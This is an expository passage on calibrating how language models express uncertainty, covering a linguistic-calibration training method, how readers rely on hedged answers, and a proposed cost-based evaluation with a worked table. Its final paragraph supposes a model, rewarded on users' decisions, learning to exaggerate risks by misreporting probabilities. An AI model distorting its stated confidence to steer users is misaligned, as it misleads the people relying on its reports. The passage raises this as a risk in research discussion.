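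In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a language model on what readers conclude from its text. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to answer a related question, giving a probability for each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated, whatever words the model used.

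In the first stage of training, the researchers sample many paragraphs on the same topic and have another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. If one band appears in 90% of the samples and another in 5%, the merged paragraph includes both, with confidence to match. The researchers fine-tune the model on these merged paragraphs, and in the second stage they train it on the reward by reinforcement learning. Llama 2 7B trained this way was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This held in human and automated evaluations, and on scientific questions and biographies, which it had not trained on.

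This approach directly addresses the misreading of "probably", because the model scores lower if its reader comes away 90% sure of an answer that is 70% likely to be right. Band and colleagues consider abstentions suboptimal because they give the reader no plausible claims to weigh. But their guarantee assumes that readers who have the right probability make the best decision. LeClerc's participants had exactly the right probabilities and still took too many risks. The result also depends on the reader used in training, and people who read the same words differently could still come away with the wrong probability.

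### Scoring the decisions people make

LeClerc's method offers a way to score actual decisions instead of ideal ones. An evaluator could give people AI answers to questions with known answers, set a price for checking and a penalty for relying on a wrong answer, and pay them according to the result. If a share r of participants rely on an answer and the rest check it, the average expense is

α(1 − r) + r × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right).

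Averaging this over all the questions gives the expense people actually incurred, which the evaluator can compare with α, the expense of looking everything up. Repeating the test at several prices would give a value curve for real users. *Rel-A.I* (2024) also proposes evaluating language models by how people rely on them.

The table uses the published reliance rates to show how such a score might work for answers with a 70% chance of being right. It assumes that both kinds of user respond to each phrase as the trivia players did, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

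| Response | Share who rely | Expense at α = 0.5 | Expense at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Abstention | 0% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ideal use of "70%" | – | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The evaluator should also ask participants how likely they think each answer is to be right, and then calculate what they would have lost by applying the cost-loss rule to their own estimates. If that loss is high, they are misreading the hedges, and better wording might help. If it is low but their actual loss is high, they understand the hedges but choose badly, so the developer might do better to add advice based on each user's stakes, as LeClerc did.

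Training a model on people's actual decisions would be riskier than evaluating it on them, because the model could learn to exaggerate risks. LeClerc's participants tended to salt only above a 31% chance of freezing, so a forecaster rewarded for how their decisions turned out might report a 20% chance as 35%. That would help people who take too many risks, but a user with α = 0.3 who follows the cost-loss rule would salt unnecessarily, losing an average of 0.1L each time.
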